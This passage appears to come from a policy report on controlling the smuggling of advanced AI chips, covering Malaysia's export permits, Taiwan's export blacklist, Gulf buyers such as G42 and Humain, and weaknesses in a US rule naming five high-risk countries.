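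Malaysia has formally gone further, requiring a permit since July 2025 for anyone who exports powerful American AI chips or moves them through the country, with at least 30 days' notice. Smugglers are unlikely to apply, and the servers Malaysia seized in 2026 had false descriptions. But the requirement gives customs officers grounds under Malaysian law to stop a shipment, so they do not have to enforce a foreign rule. It does not restrict Chinese companies that rent chips inside Malaysia, a business that has helped attract data-centre investment.

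Taiwan has the strongest security reasons of its own to keep advanced technology from China. It put Huawei and the chip maker SMIC on its export blacklist in June 2025, and its prosecutors have brought the case over B300 servers. According to Timewell, it added 18 items to its controls in February 2026, including chip-making tools and quantum computers but not AI chips. Taiwanese companies build many of the world's AI servers, so stricter checks on those servers would heavily burden Taiwan's own exporters.

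The Gulf states matter more as large buyers of AI chips than as known smuggling routes. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, if they met security and reporting requirements. Avellar and Grunewald report that G42 is developing a system to show how customers use its computing power. Washington has more influence over these two companies than over a reseller in a transit port, because both want further deliveries. But Gulf governments want to sell computing power abroad and keep good relations with China, so they may not want Washington to choose their customers.

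The United States could encourage cooperation by easing licence rules for countries that catch smugglers, but the November rule has no provision for this. It also gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of five high-risk countries, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. A government that wants its country off the list therefore has little guidance on which failures to correct.
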